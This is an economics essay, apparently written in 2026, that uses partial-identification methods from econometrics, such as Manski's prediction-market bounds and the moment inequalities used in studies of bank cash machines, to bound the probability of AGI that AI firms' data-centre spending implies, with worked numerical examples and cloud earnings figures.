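# Bounding beliefs about AGI from AI investment: partial identification applied to capital expenditure

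## What spending can show about beliefs

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a firm's spending on long-lived assets. At the largest technology firms, it goes mainly to data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), including their chips, servers, buildings and power supply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a June 2026 working paper by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and that forecasts put the 2026 figure at roughly double that. Many people infer from sums of this size that the firms must expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

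Some writers infer beliefs about AGI from AI spending informally. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler AI Race* (2026), a trade commentary, remarks that most technology chief executives seem to think AGI could be more disruptive than the internet. The investor David Cahn goes further in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, arguing that only AGI can explain spending like that of Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. Wachter and Wachter use a more formal method, revealed preference, which infers what people want or expect from what they choose, but they apply it to the size of a productivity boom rather than to AGI as such.

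*The biggest bet in history*, a LessWrong post of July 2026, estimates that about $2.5 trillion of hardware purchases would have to earn roughly $670 billion a year in profit to cover the chips' loss of value and a normal return to shareholders. Ordinary business may seem unlikely to yield that much, which is partly why it is tempting to infer that investors expect profits from AGI. Doubters mostly accept the figures but dispute this inference. Someone who regards the build-out as a bubble would attribute the same spending to a mistake or a fear of being left behind.

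A weaker question is more likely to be answerable: which probabilities of AGI, and which arrival dates, are consistent with the spending, given only modest assumptions about what data centres earn, how firms treat risk and what limits them? No published study appears to have computed such a range for AGI from capex, so the calculations below are original unless attributed to a named source.

### Investment as an implicit forecast

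*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists investment among the ways of forecasting AGI, along with expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power and the extrapolation of trends. It argues that investment by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta "constitutes an implicit forecast", and these firms, unlike survey respondents, have money at stake. The review discloses that language models drafted most of its prose, which the researchers then checked and revised.

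They support this with a comparison of scale. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, received roughly $500 million over a decade. As of February 2025, the four firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and that figure has since risen. Comparing one project with the combined budgets of four giant companies exaggerates the contrast, but the present investment is clearly much larger. It is still unclear how much of it depends on AGI and how much on renting out servers and selling better advertising.

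Sarma and colleagues warn of circularity. The firms that invest most are often the ones that announce the boldest timelines, so a reader who counts the announcement and the investment as two pieces of evidence may be counting one opinion twice. This is a serious problem for judging whether AGI is near. It matters less for learning what the firms believe, because investment can show a firm's belief even if that belief is wrong.

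A firm may invest in AI because falling behind a rival that reaches AGI first would be catastrophic, even if it has not concluded that AGI is imminent. In a hypothetical case, a firm would lose 1,000 of existing profit if a rival beat it to AGI, and spending 100 now lowers the chance of that loss from 15 percent to 5 percent. The spending breaks even because it reduces the expected loss by 100, though the firm expects no new revenue and may think AGI is no more than 15 percent likely. An observer who compared the spending only with the revenue from AGI would greatly overestimate the firm's confidence that AGI is coming.

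The remaining concern in the review is market structure. A small number of hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres) hold much of the capital and have few comparably attractive places to invest it. A firm with plenty of cash and no better project will accept a lower return, so it needs less optimism about AI to justify investing. The scale of the spending may therefore reflect which firms hold the cash as much as anyone's conviction about AGI timelines.

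### Why one purchase fits many beliefs

Even without competition and spare cash, it would be hard to infer beliefs about AGI from spending, because a purchase depends on both how likely the buyer thinks AGI is and how much they expect to earn if it arrives. Suppose a machine costs 100 and earns nothing unless AGI arrives. One buyer puts the probability of AGI at 2 percent and thinks it would make the machine worth 5,000. Another puts it at 80 percent and thinks it would make the machine worth 125. The expected value is 100 for both, so each is just willing to buy. An outsider who sees only the purchases can't tell that the buyers' probabilities differ by a factor of forty.

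The invoice shows only that the buyer's probability of AGI times the payoff is at least 100, and both numbers are unknown. Watching the same buyer purchase ten thousand machines on the same terms adds no information, because every purchase implies the same condition. An assumption about the payoff does narrow the range. If nobody could sensibly expect the machine to be worth more than 1,000, the buyer must put the probability of AGI at 10 percent or higher, though the purchase doesn't show how much higher.

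"The firm's belief" is shorthand for a probability that would make the purchase reasonable by the firm's own standards. A company's directors, engineers and lenders may disagree, and the company need not hold any single probability in the way a person might. A board could also approve the purchase for other reasons, in which case the belief cannot be inferred from the purchase.

### Partial identification and its price

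Econometricians study this problem under the name partial identification. A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, and partially identified if they leave more than one value but fewer than logic alone allows. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the usual term for the remaining values, the identified set. For a probability, logic allows anything from 0 to 1, and the identified set is often an interval inside that range, with ends called the lower bound and the upper bound.

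Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has done more than anyone to develop partial identification. One of his standard examples is missing survey answers. Suppose 100 people receive a yes-or-no question, 80 reply, and 60 of them say yes. The true share of yes is 60 percent if the 20 people who didn't reply would all have said no, and 80 percent if they would all have said yes. The identified set therefore runs from 60 to 80 percent. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but this is an identification problem, so a survey ten times larger with the same nonresponse rate would leave the set just as wide.

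A researcher can get a single number by assuming that whether people respond is unrelated to what they would answer, which gives 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for observational data. The estimate's precision comes from the assumption, so a reader who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the estimate.

In 2003, Manski named this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less credible the conclusion. The law gives no scale for measuring credibility. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that with given data, an analyst can reach a more powerful conclusion only by assuming more, which makes the conclusion less credible. Better data can ease this dilemma. For capex, that might mean a firm's internal revenue forecasts, or a record of the projects it turned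 down and the terms on offer.

In *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2019) describes the working procedure that follows from the law. The analyst first establishes what the data alone reveal, then adds assumptions in stages and reports what each one changes. This may produce a single value, but the analyst does not choose assumptions in order to get one. Molinari also distinguishes the *sharp* identified set, which contains exactly the values compatible with the data and assumptions, from an outer region, which contains the sharp set and perhaps some incompatible values. An outer region is often much easier to calculate, and it can settle a question if the whole region lies on one side of the relevant threshold.

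Not everyone has found such ranges worthwhile. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors looked too large to be useful. That is a reasonable objection when someone has to act on the number, but it does not show that a narrower answer is correct. Arguments over AI spending already contain a good deal of what Manski calls dueling certitudes, contradictory conclusions that rest on different assumptions. One commentator assumes that ordinary AI revenue will stay small and concludes that the firms expect AGI, while another assumes that the firms are trying to keep up with each other and concludes that they have no particular expectation. A range computed under both assumptions would at least show where the two disagree.

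### What a market price fixes

Capex is messy evidence about beliefs, so it helps to see how the method works on a clean example, prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. When a contract trades at 50 cents, newspapers commonly report the price as a 50 percent chance that the event will occur. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what the price implies about traders' beliefs.

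His model has many traders, none large enough to move the price. Each has a fixed budget of *y* dollars and a personal probability *q* that the event will occur. Traders are risk-neutral, meaning that a dollar lost counts as much as a dollar gained, and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. One contract costs π and pays if the event occurs, and another costs 1 − π and pays if it does not.

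A risk-neutral trader with *q* above π sees a bargain in the first contract and puts the whole budget into it, which buys *y*/π contracts. A trader with *q* below π puts everything into the second. On the supply side, Manski follows the rule of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where a trader with *y* dollars starts with *y* contracts of each kind. Demand for the first contract must equal its supply:

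(1/π) × (average budget) × (share of traders with *q* > π) = average budget

The average budget cancels, and what remains is

share of traders with *q* > π = π.

At a price of 0.5, half of the traders have beliefs above the price and half have beliefs below it. At a price of 0.33, only a third have beliefs above it. A dollar then buys about three contracts on the event happening but only one and a half on it not happening, so it takes two traders with beliefs below the price to balance each trader with a belief above it.

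The condition fixes how many traders stand on each side of the price and leaves open how far from it they stand. To find the lowest possible average belief, push everyone down as far as the condition permits. The fraction π who must be above the price sit just above it, and the other 1 − π sit at zero:

lowest mean = π × π + (1 − π) × 0 = π²

For the highest, push everyone up. The fraction π are certain of the event, and the rest sit just below the price:

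highest mean = π × 1 + (1 − π) × π = 2π − π²

Mixtures of these two extreme populations produce every average in between, so the bound is sharp. A price of 0.5 is compatible with any mean belief between 0.25 and 0.75. At a price of 0.1, the interval is narrower, from 0.01 to 0.19. For any price π, the interval is centered on π and has width 2π(1 − π), which is greatest at π = 0.5.

Manski also considers traders who revise their beliefs after seeing the price. The result still holds as long as no trader's belief moves from one side of the price to the other. If budgets and beliefs are related, the result changes form. The condition then describes dollars instead of people, and a few rich enthusiasts can hold the price well above what most traders think. This matters for inferring general opinion about AGI from capex, because a few companies supply most of the dollars.

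### The reply, and how far it carries over

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that Manski had picked the least favourable case. Risk-neutral traders stake everything on the smallest disagreement with the price, and real people seldom do. Wolfers and Zitzewitz instead gave their traders logarithmic utility, under which each further dollar matters less the richer a person already is. Such a trader buys

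*x* = *y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, with a negative *x* meaning a sale. The amount grows in direct proportion to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales must cancel across the market, and if wealth is unrelated to belief they cancel only when the gaps average out to zero, which means that π equals the mean of *q*. The whole interval collapses to a point.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested how closely prices track mean beliefs when traders do not have logarithmic utility. In simulations where beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean belief for other kinds of risk-averse traders, and only risk-neutral traders produced larger gaps. They also examined a real contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which stood at 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when polls showed that about 62 percent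 of the public thought him the likelier winner. Across all the utility functions and belief distributions they tried, these two figures implied a mean belief between roughly 0.54 and 0.59.

This is a good answer for elections and football matches. It still obeys the law of decreasing credibility, since adding an assumption about risk narrowed the interval, and the paper's evidence on that assumption is unsettled. On the usual scale of risk aversion, where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 is logarithmic, a value of about 5 best fitted data from a football forecasting contest, while 1 or 2 best fitted stock options compared with a consumer survey. The paper notes that these measurements are not robust, and none of them concern corporate boards.

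The spread of beliefs is the bigger obstacle to applying the reply to AGI. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that price and mean belief may diverge when beliefs are very widely spread, especially when they fall into two camps. Opinion on AGI seems to fit this description. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, whereas the median researcher in a large survey gave 2047 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The survey's more demanding definition accounts for part of the gap. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions even when they agree on a definition.

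Another objection to Manski's paper does not dispute his algebra. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper "something of a red herring". The post argues that advocates of prediction markets claim prices forecast events well, and that a price can do this without matching any group's average belief. This seems right about prediction markets, where thousands of settled contracts allow a check. AGI capex has no such record, because no bet on AGI has yet paid out or expired in a way that would show whether heavy spending predicts AGI. Whether spending predicts AGI is also a different question from what the spenders believe.

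### From a contract to a data centre

A prediction-market contract specifies its payoff, event and closing date, and a trader who thinks the price is too high can bet the other way. Even so, when the price is midway between 0 and 1, the price alone leaves an interval of possible beliefs half as wide as the full logical range. A data centre has no such contract terms and gives sceptics no way to bet against it. Its owner will earn something from it if AGI never arrives and an unknown amount more if AGI does, but no one has specified what would count as AGI or by when it must arrive. The owner may also have wanted a larger data centre but been unable to get the chips.

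Two things are therefore unknown: the probability a firm gives to AGI arriving while its equipment is still useful, and how the firm spreads its probability of AGI's arrival over the coming years. The timing matters because a data centre that would pay off in 2040 is of little use if its chips wear out in 2031.

To learn anything about either, an analyst has to supply three things that the contract would have stated. The first is the payoff from a unit of capacity over its life, both with AGI and without it. The second is the firm's attitude to risk, which covers the return it demands, how heavily it weighs a loss against a gain, and how much a dollar would be worth to it in a world with AGI. The third is the set of constraints, such as scarce chips, power or finance, that can hold spending below what the firm would have chosen.

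## Turning a spending decision into a lower and an upper bound

The simplest case is a risk-neutral firm that can install as much data-centre capacity as it wants. Each unit of capacity costs *C*. Over its life the unit earns *v0* if AGI does not arrive in that time and *v1* if it does. Both are present values, discounted at the return the firm requires, so a unit that earns exactly *C* gives shareholders only that return. The unknown is *p*, the firm's probability that AGI will arrive during the unit's life.

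### The last unit and the next one

If the firm buys a unit, the amount it expects the unit to earn must be at least the cost:

*p* × *v1* + (1 − *p*) × *v0* ≥ *C*

Capacity is presumably worth more with AGI than without it, so *v1* − *v0* is positive. Subtracting *v0* from both sides and dividing by that difference gives a lower bound on the probability:

*p* ≥ (*C* − *v0*) / (*v1* − *v0*)

Every unit the firm bought gives a bound of this form. The last unit gives the highest bound, because a firm normally installs its most profitable capacity first.

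The upper bound comes from the unit that the firm could have bought next and didn't. Call its cost *C′* and its payoffs *v0′* and *v1′*. If the firm was free to continue, it must have expected this unit to earn no more than it cost, so

*p* ≤ (*C′* − *v0′*) / (*v1′* − *v0′*)

Suppose that every unit costs 100 and that the last one bought earns 60 without AGI and 400 with it. The lower bound is then 40/340, or 11.8 percent. The next unit would serve slightly less eager customers and earn 55 without AGI and 380 with it, so the upper bound is 45/325, or 13.8 percent. A firm that put the probability of AGI at 10 percent would have stopped sooner, because it would have expected only 94 from the last unit, while a firm that put it at 15 percent would have bought the next unit, because it would have expected nearly 104 from it.

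A firm's spending gives an upper bound only if the firm chose not to spend more. If it stopped because it ran out of chips or electricity, we get only the lower bound.

Both formulas need the payoffs of a particular unit, but company accounts mostly report averages. Suppose the firm earns an average payoff of 80 per unit across all its capacity without AGI, and 600 with it. Using these averages gives 20/520, or 3.8 percent. This is a valid but weak lower bound, because earlier units earn more than the last. It would be wrong as an upper bound, since the firm's probability is at least 11.8 percent.

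### The same bounds as odds

Rearranging the buying condition puts the possible gain on one side and the possible loss on the other:

*p* × (*v1* − *C*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (*C* − *v0*)

Write *G* for the gain, *v1* − *C*, and *L* for the loss, *C* − *v0*. Then

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ *L* / *G*

The firm is in effect betting 40 to win 300, so it must think the odds of AGI are at least 40 to 300, or 2 to 15. That is a probability of 2/17, the same 11.8 percent as before. For the next unit, the loss is 45 and the gain is 280, and the firm's odds can be no higher than 45 to 280.

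The required odds halve if the gain doubles, and double if the loss doubles. For example, if the last unit would earn 700 with AGI instead of 400, its gain rises from 300 to 600, and the lower bound falls from 11.8 to 6.3 percent.

Some decisions don't narrow the range of probabilities the firm could assign to AGI. If the last unit would earn 100 or more from ordinary cloud business, the firm wouldn't lose money on it even without AGI, so the lower bound is zero. If the next unit would lose money even with AGI, a firm certain of AGI would also decline it, so the upper bound is one.

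### Payoffs known only within a range

An outsider doesn't know that the last unit earns 60 without AGI and 400 with it. Suppose anyone can defend only ranges for these payoffs, 40 to 90 without AGI and 200 to 1,000 with it. The next unit earns somewhat less, 30 to 80 without AGI and 150 to 800 with it. (Judging whether such ranges are reasonable for real data centres would require evidence on revenue.) A probability of AGI now stays in the identified set if at least one combination of payoffs within the ranges makes it sensible both to buy the last unit and to decline the next.

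Raising either payoff makes a unit more attractive, so a buyer needs less confidence in AGI to justify it. The lowest possible bound therefore uses the highest payoffs for the last unit, and the highest possible bound uses the lowest payoffs for the next one. Calculating the bounds at all four corners of the ranges shows how much the choice matters:

| No-AGI payoff | AGI payoff | Lower bound, from the last unit | Upper bound, from the next unit |
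|---|---|---|---|
| Low (40; next unit 30) | Low (200; next unit 150) | 37.5% | **58.3%** |
| Low (40; next unit 30) | High (1,000; next unit 800) | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| High (90; next unit 80) | Low (200; next unit 150) | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| High (90; next unit 80) | High (1,000; next unit 800) | **1.1%** | 2.8% |

The interval runs from 1.1 to 58.3 percent. The lower bound comes from a firm that risks 10 to gain 900, and the upper bound from one that declines to risk 70 to gain 50. The interval is also sharp in Molinari's sense, meaning that it contains no impossible values. As the payoffs move gradually from the bottom row of the table to the top row, the permitted probabilities rise from 1.1 to 58.3 percent without a gap, and at every step the next unit earns less than the last.

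Most of this width comes from not knowing the payoffs, so smaller units would narrow the interval only partly. If the firm bought capacity in units a tenth of the size, the next unit would earn almost as much per dollar as the last, and an outsider who knew the payoffs could narrow the original interval from 11.8–13.8 percent to 11.8–12.0 percent. Ever smaller units would shrink it to a single number. But for an outsider who knows only the ranges, the interval would still run from 1.1 to 37.5 percent even if the next unit were identical to the last, because its payoffs could be as low as 40 and 200.

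Knowing the AGI payoffs would narrow the interval more than knowing the no-AGI payoffs. An outsider who learned that the AGI payoffs were 400 and 380, but nothing more about the no-AGI payoffs, could narrow the interval to between 3.2 and 20.0 percent. Learning instead that the no-AGI payoffs were 60 and 55 would leave it between 4.3 and 47.4 percent. Unfortunately, the no-AGI payoffs, which come from ordinary revenue, are easier to study.

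### Bids as bounds

Economists bounded unknown quantities long before they applied the method to firms' choices. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces the practice to Gini in 1921 and Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the data contained measurement error. Auctions were an early application of the idea to strategic behaviour.

In an English auction, bidders call out rising prices until only one is left. The standard model assumes that each bidder holds down a button as the price rises continuously and releases it when the price reaches what the item is worth to them. Real bidders raise the price in jumps, so their last bid may be well below what the item is worth to them, and some never bid at all. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) replaces the button model with two assumptions. Bidders do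 not bid more than they are willing to pay, and they do not let a rival win at a price they are willing to beat.

If a bidder in an auction stops at 70 and a rival wins at 90, with a minimum increment of 1, the loser's valuation lies between 70 and 91. The loser's bid of 70 gives the lower bound, like a firm's last purchase, and the decision not to bid 91 gives the upper bound, like the unit the firm declined. The winner's valuation is at least 90 but has no upper bound, because the bidding ended before the winner turned down a higher price.

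Haile and Tamer applied this to timber auctions run by the US Forest Service between 1982 and 1990. The median top bid was about $55,600 and the median gap between the two highest bids was $309, so their bounds on what bidders would pay were tight. The bounds on the best reserve price, the lowest price the seller should accept, were much wider. If keeping the trees was worth $20 per thousand board feet to the Service, the profit-maximising reserve price could be from about $62 to $110. The bounds still showed that the Service was charging less than a profit-maximising seller would, because the actual reserve price averaged around $54, slightly below the lower bound even if keeping the trees was worth nothing. However, the Service also had aims other than profit.

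These bounds rely on bidders' valuations being independent of one another, given the tract's characteristics. *Incomplete English auction models with heterogeneity* (Chesher and Rosen, 2017) keeps the two bidding assumptions but drops independence. Haile and Tamer leave open a harder case, in which bidders revise their estimates of the item's worth as they watch one another bid. AI firms probably resemble that case, since a rival's large chip order may change a firm's view of AGI.

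### How many cash machines a bank installs

*Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2014) compares the last unit with the next almost exactly as above. The units are cash machines, and the unknown is the average cost of installing and running one, instead of a belief. Joy Ishii, a coauthor, had already estimated how customers choose banks and how banks set interest rates, so the researchers could calculate what each bank would have earned with one machine more or one fewer.

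A bank that installed its last machine must have expected it to bring in at least what it cost. The extra revenue from the last machine, averaged across banks, is therefore an upper bound on the average cost of a machine. The average extra revenue that one more machine would have brought is a lower bound, because the banks chose not to install it. For 291 banks in ten Massachusetts markets in 2002, the upper bound was $25,283 and the lower bound was $24,452. Sampling error added more uncertainty than the gap between the bounds, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from $20,544 to $29,006.

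Nearly 5.5 percent of the banks had no machines, so there was no last machine to remove. Leaving these banks out could make the upper bound too low, because they may have had none because their costs were high. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that banks' costs were distributed symmetrically around the average, which raised the upper bound to roughly $26,500.

Conditions like these, which need to hold only on average, are called moment inequalities. Averaging allows for banks' mistakes. One bank may expect $30,000 from a machine that brings in $20,000, while another expects $20,000 and gets $30,000. As long as these errors average out to zero, the researchers can use realised revenue without knowing what each bank expected. The ordered probit, a standard alternative, could not be fitted to these data because it does not allow for such errors. For some banks, the machine they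 declined would apparently have earned more than the last one they bought, so no cost could explain both choices.

The same thing can happen with a data centre. If the next unit in the running example would earn 65 or 420, the upper bound drops to 9.9 percent while the lower bound stays at 11.8 percent, and no probability satisfies both. An empty set like this is evidence that an assumption is wrong. Pakes and colleagues had a similar problem when they added conditions based on market size, the number of banks in each market and the number of branches each bank had. No single cost satisfied all the inequalities, and a statistical test rejected the expanded model.

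The banks were also competing, and the researchers measured each machine's value as the bank's profit with it minus its profit without it, given what rivals did. The payoffs of a data-centre unit should be measured the same way. Suppose that with AGI the last unit would bring in 250 of new revenue and protect 150 of existing profit that a rival would otherwise take. Its AGI payoff is then 400, and the lower bound is 11.8 percent. Counting only the new revenue would put the bound too high, at 40/190, or 21.1 percent.

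Decisions to withdraw from a market can also supply bounds. *Inference on Partially Identified Parameters with Separable Nuisance Parameters* (2025) gives the example of firms that sell vehicles. Launching a vehicle model implies an upper bound on its sunk cost, and dropping one implies a lower bound on the part of that cost the firm recovers. A firm that keeps old chips it could sell makes a similar choice, with the resale price in place of *C*. If a used unit would sell for 70, or earn 45 without AGI and 350 with it, keeping it implies that the firm assigns AGI a probability of at least 25/305, or 8.2 percent.

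### When the analyst can only list plausible expectations

Pakes and colleagues could calculate what a cash machine earns. Manski (2017), in *More on random utility models with bounded ambiguity*, considers what to do when the researcher cannot determine exactly what people expected. His example is a commuter who chooses between driving and public transport. Researchers typically predict the travel times with a traffic model and assume that the commuter expects the same times. Manski thinks this assumption has little foundation. He proposes listing expectations that the commuter might plausibly hold, then keeping all possible preferences that would make the commuter's actual choice the best one under at least one of those expectations.

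The interval from 1.1 to 58.3 percent follows the same rule, applied to a different unknown. Manski lets expectations range over a set to learn about preferences. This calculation fixes preferences by treating the firm as risk-neutral, and lets payoffs range over a set to learn about the probability.

Manski also warns that the identified set generally has no limits if the researcher can almost never tell whether a person's expectations favour one option or the other. In the data-centre example, the lower bound falls to zero once the range for the last unit's no-AGI payoff reaches 100, because the purchase might then pay for itself without AGI. The upper bound rises to 100 percent once the range for the next unit's AGI payoff reaches down to 100. If both ranges reach 100, the spending places no limits on the buyer's probability of AGI.

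His second extension drops the assumption that people hold a single probability. A board might think only that the chance of AGI is between 5 and 20 percent. Manski assumes that such a decision-maker avoids any option that is worse under every probability in the range. Buying the last unit shows that the top of the board's range is at least 11.8 percent, and declining the next unit shows that the bottom is at most 13.8 percent. Ranges of 5 to 20 percent and 1 to 90 percent both satisfy these conditions, so the bounds reveal much less about a board that is unsure of its own probability.

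Manski regards all this as second best to asking people what they expect, but one experiment suggests that the two approaches can agree. Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010), in *Bounding preference parameters under different assumptions about beliefs*, studied a game in which one player, the sender, decides how much money to entrust to another. They bounded the senders' preferences under several assumptions about their beliefs, then estimated the same preferences from beliefs the senders stated. The estimates fell inside the bounds the researchers considered most reasonable.

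Getting the expectations wrong can change the answer. *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2020) estimated what voters cared about in the 2017 UK general election under different assumptions about how much they knew. Several conclusions that held when voters were assumed to be fully informed, or fully uninformed, lost clear support without either assumption. For AI spending, the payoffs in the formula therefore have to be the ones the firm expected when it bought, even if an outsider now has better figures.

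Price changes can also reveal what buyers expect. Harris (2021), in *Identifying and Estimating Perceived Returns to Binary Investments*, considers yes-or-no investments such as going to college. He assumes that buyers know for certain that each extra dollar of cost removes a dollar of profit. A researcher who sees how many people decide not to invest when the price rises by an amount they are aware of can then work out what return those who still invest perceive, even if everyone's beliefs are mistaken. If a firm still bought the last unit at a cost of 110, the lower bound would rise from 11.8 to 14.7 percent. But Harris's method measures the perceived return as a whole, so it would not separate the firm's probability of AGI from the payoff it expects.

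### Beliefs behind asset prices

*Robust identification of investor beliefs* (Chen, Hansen and Hansen, 2020) comes closest to this report's aim because it bounds beliefs directly. Asset prices reflect both investors' beliefs and their attitudes to risk. Economists usually separate the two by assuming rational expectations, meaning that investors' probabilities match historical frequencies. They then attribute whatever those probabilities can't explain to risk aversion, which sometimes has to be implausibly high. Chen and colleagues instead fix risk aversion at 1, the case of logarithmic utility, and calculate how far beliefs must depart from the historical frequencies to explain the returns.

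They do this by giving each possible outcome a positive weight that raises or lowers its historical probability. Many sets of weights fit the returns, so they limit how far the new probabilities may differ from the historical ones, using relative entropy, a measure of how easily data could tell two distributions apart. Their illustration uses quarterly US returns from 1954 to 2016 and has twelve conditions, one for each of four returns under low, middling and high ratios of dividends to share prices.

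The smallest departure from rational expectations that fits has a relative entropy of 0.0284. At that distance, it takes about 24 more quarters of data to halve the chance of wrongly rejecting rational expectations. Chen and colleagues then allow departures up to 20 percent larger and compute the lowest and highest market returns that investors could have expected. All the resulting intervals lie below the historical averages. Under the beliefs nearest to the record, high dividend ratios, which tend to precede high returns, have a long-run probability of 4 percent, compared with 27 percent in the data.

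Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 20 percent allowance is arbitrary, and they leave readers to judge whether beliefs this far from the record are plausible. If such beliefs are implausible, investors may instead dislike risk more than the model assumes.

The historical record is not a usable baseline for AGI. AGI did not occur in any quarter from 1954 to 2016, so a baseline distribution drawn from those quarters gives it zero probability, and reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. An analyst could add AGI to the baseline, but would then have to choose its starting probability and its effect on returns.

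### Why AGI leaves nothing to average

The cash-machine and asset-price studies rely heavily on averages. Banks' separate mistakes can cancel out, and decades of returns show how often each market condition occurred. A firm's investment in AI gives no comparable set of outcomes. If the firm owns ten thousand units like the last one in the running example, they all earn 400 or all earn 60, depending on whether AGI arrives during their lives. Any mistake the firm made about AGI therefore affects every unit and can't average out across them.

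Waiting would not solve this. Suppose the firm put the probability at 12 percent and the units wore out before AGI arrived. The accounts would show average earnings of 60 against a cost of 100, and the loss would look like a systematic error. But a firm that gives AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving in time expects that it won't, so the loss would be weak evidence that the 12 percent was unreasonable. Using accounts from several firms would add little, since all of them are waiting for the same event.

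The analyst therefore has to assume the payoffs. Earnings from older chips give some evidence about the no-AGI payoff. There is no earnings record for the AGI payoff, so the analyst has to propose a range for it and defend both ends.

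## Setting the payoffs with and without AGI

The no-AGI payoff, *v0*, determines whether we can infer anything about a firm's belief in AGI from its spending. If the firm could reasonably have expected ordinary AI business to cover the cost of the last unit it bought, the lower bound on the probability it assigns to AGI is zero, even if the business never covers that cost. In the running example, the unit cost 100 and the range for *v0* stopped at 90. The lower bound was 1.1 percent, and it was above zero only because the top of that range was below the unit's cost.

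### What cloud capacity earns now

The results for the third quarter of 2026 make a ceiling of 90 hard to defend. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026), which is a margin of about 39 percent. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026) reports that its margin rose from 23.7 to 36.2 percent. Operating income is what remains after running costs and depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, so by their own accounting both businesses more than cover the cost of their machines.

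Amazon's figures allow a rough estimate of the return on new capacity, which is different from the margin on all sales. AWS's quarterly operating income rose by $6.4 billion in a year, or $25.6 billion at an annual rate. Amazon spent $128 billion on capex in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cash-flow figures imply about $211 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. After depreciation, the extra income is an annual return of 20 percent on cost if the 2025 equipment produced it, or 12 percent if the later, larger purchases did.

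To turn these returns into a no-AGI payoff, suppose Amazon writes off a unit costing 100 evenly over five years. The unit brings in 32 a year in cash at the lower return (12 of operating income plus 20 of depreciation) and 40 at the higher one. The table discounts this cash at an illustrative 10 percent a year and keeps the AGI payoff at 400.

| Years the unit stays useful | *v0* at the 12% return | Lower bound | *v0* at the 20% return | Lower bound |
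|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 0 | 152 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 6.4% | 99 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 56 | 12.9% | 69 | 9.3% |

So the lifetime of the chips matters more here than the disputed return. Chang and Chan, in *IBM CEO warns AI data center investments tough to break even*, give five years as the usual lifespan of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation, and report that the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years may be more accurate. If Burry is right and Amazon knew it, the same accounts would imply some belief in AGI, but they would not imply any if Amazon expected the chips to last five years.

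Including resale value would raise the figures for shorter-lived units. If Amazon could sell a unit for 20 after three years, the sale would add 15 in present value, raising the 80 in the table to 95. But the resale price has to be the one that would hold if AGI hadn't arrived, and today's buyers of used chips may be paying partly for the chance that it will.

The Amazon estimate of the return on data centres is biased downward because the capex includes robots and satellites, and upward because some of the growth in income came from older services and fuller use of existing machines. The AI part of the business is also much smaller than AWS as a whole. According to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026), Amazon told investors in July 2026 that its AI cloud and chip businesses each had annual revenue running above $25 billion, against planned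 capex of $220 billion for the year, most of it for AI.

### Two arguments that only AGI can pay

David Cahn's 2025 essay in effect claims that *v0* is below cost. Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then being proposed for the coming decade, when people were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data-centre power. He put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $12 billion and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion. By spring 2026, according to figures collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), OpenAI was reporting about $2 billion a month and Anthropic an annual rate above $47 billion. Their combined annualised revenue had risen from roughly $17 billion to $71 billion, though the two companies may count sales made through cloud partners differently.

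Cahn exempted Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were mainly pursuing the adoption of existing AI. Of the firms he did have in mind, Meta is the interesting case because it has no large cloud business to fall back on, though it does have advertising. Its revenue rose 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), and its finance chief, Susan Li, credits AI recommendations with improving advertising revenue, according to the German investor article *Meta-Aktie* (2026). Meta's chips therefore have a no-AGI payoff, but its size is unknown. Recommending videos may need far less hardware than training a frontier model, so a small part of the build-out could account for most of the gain.

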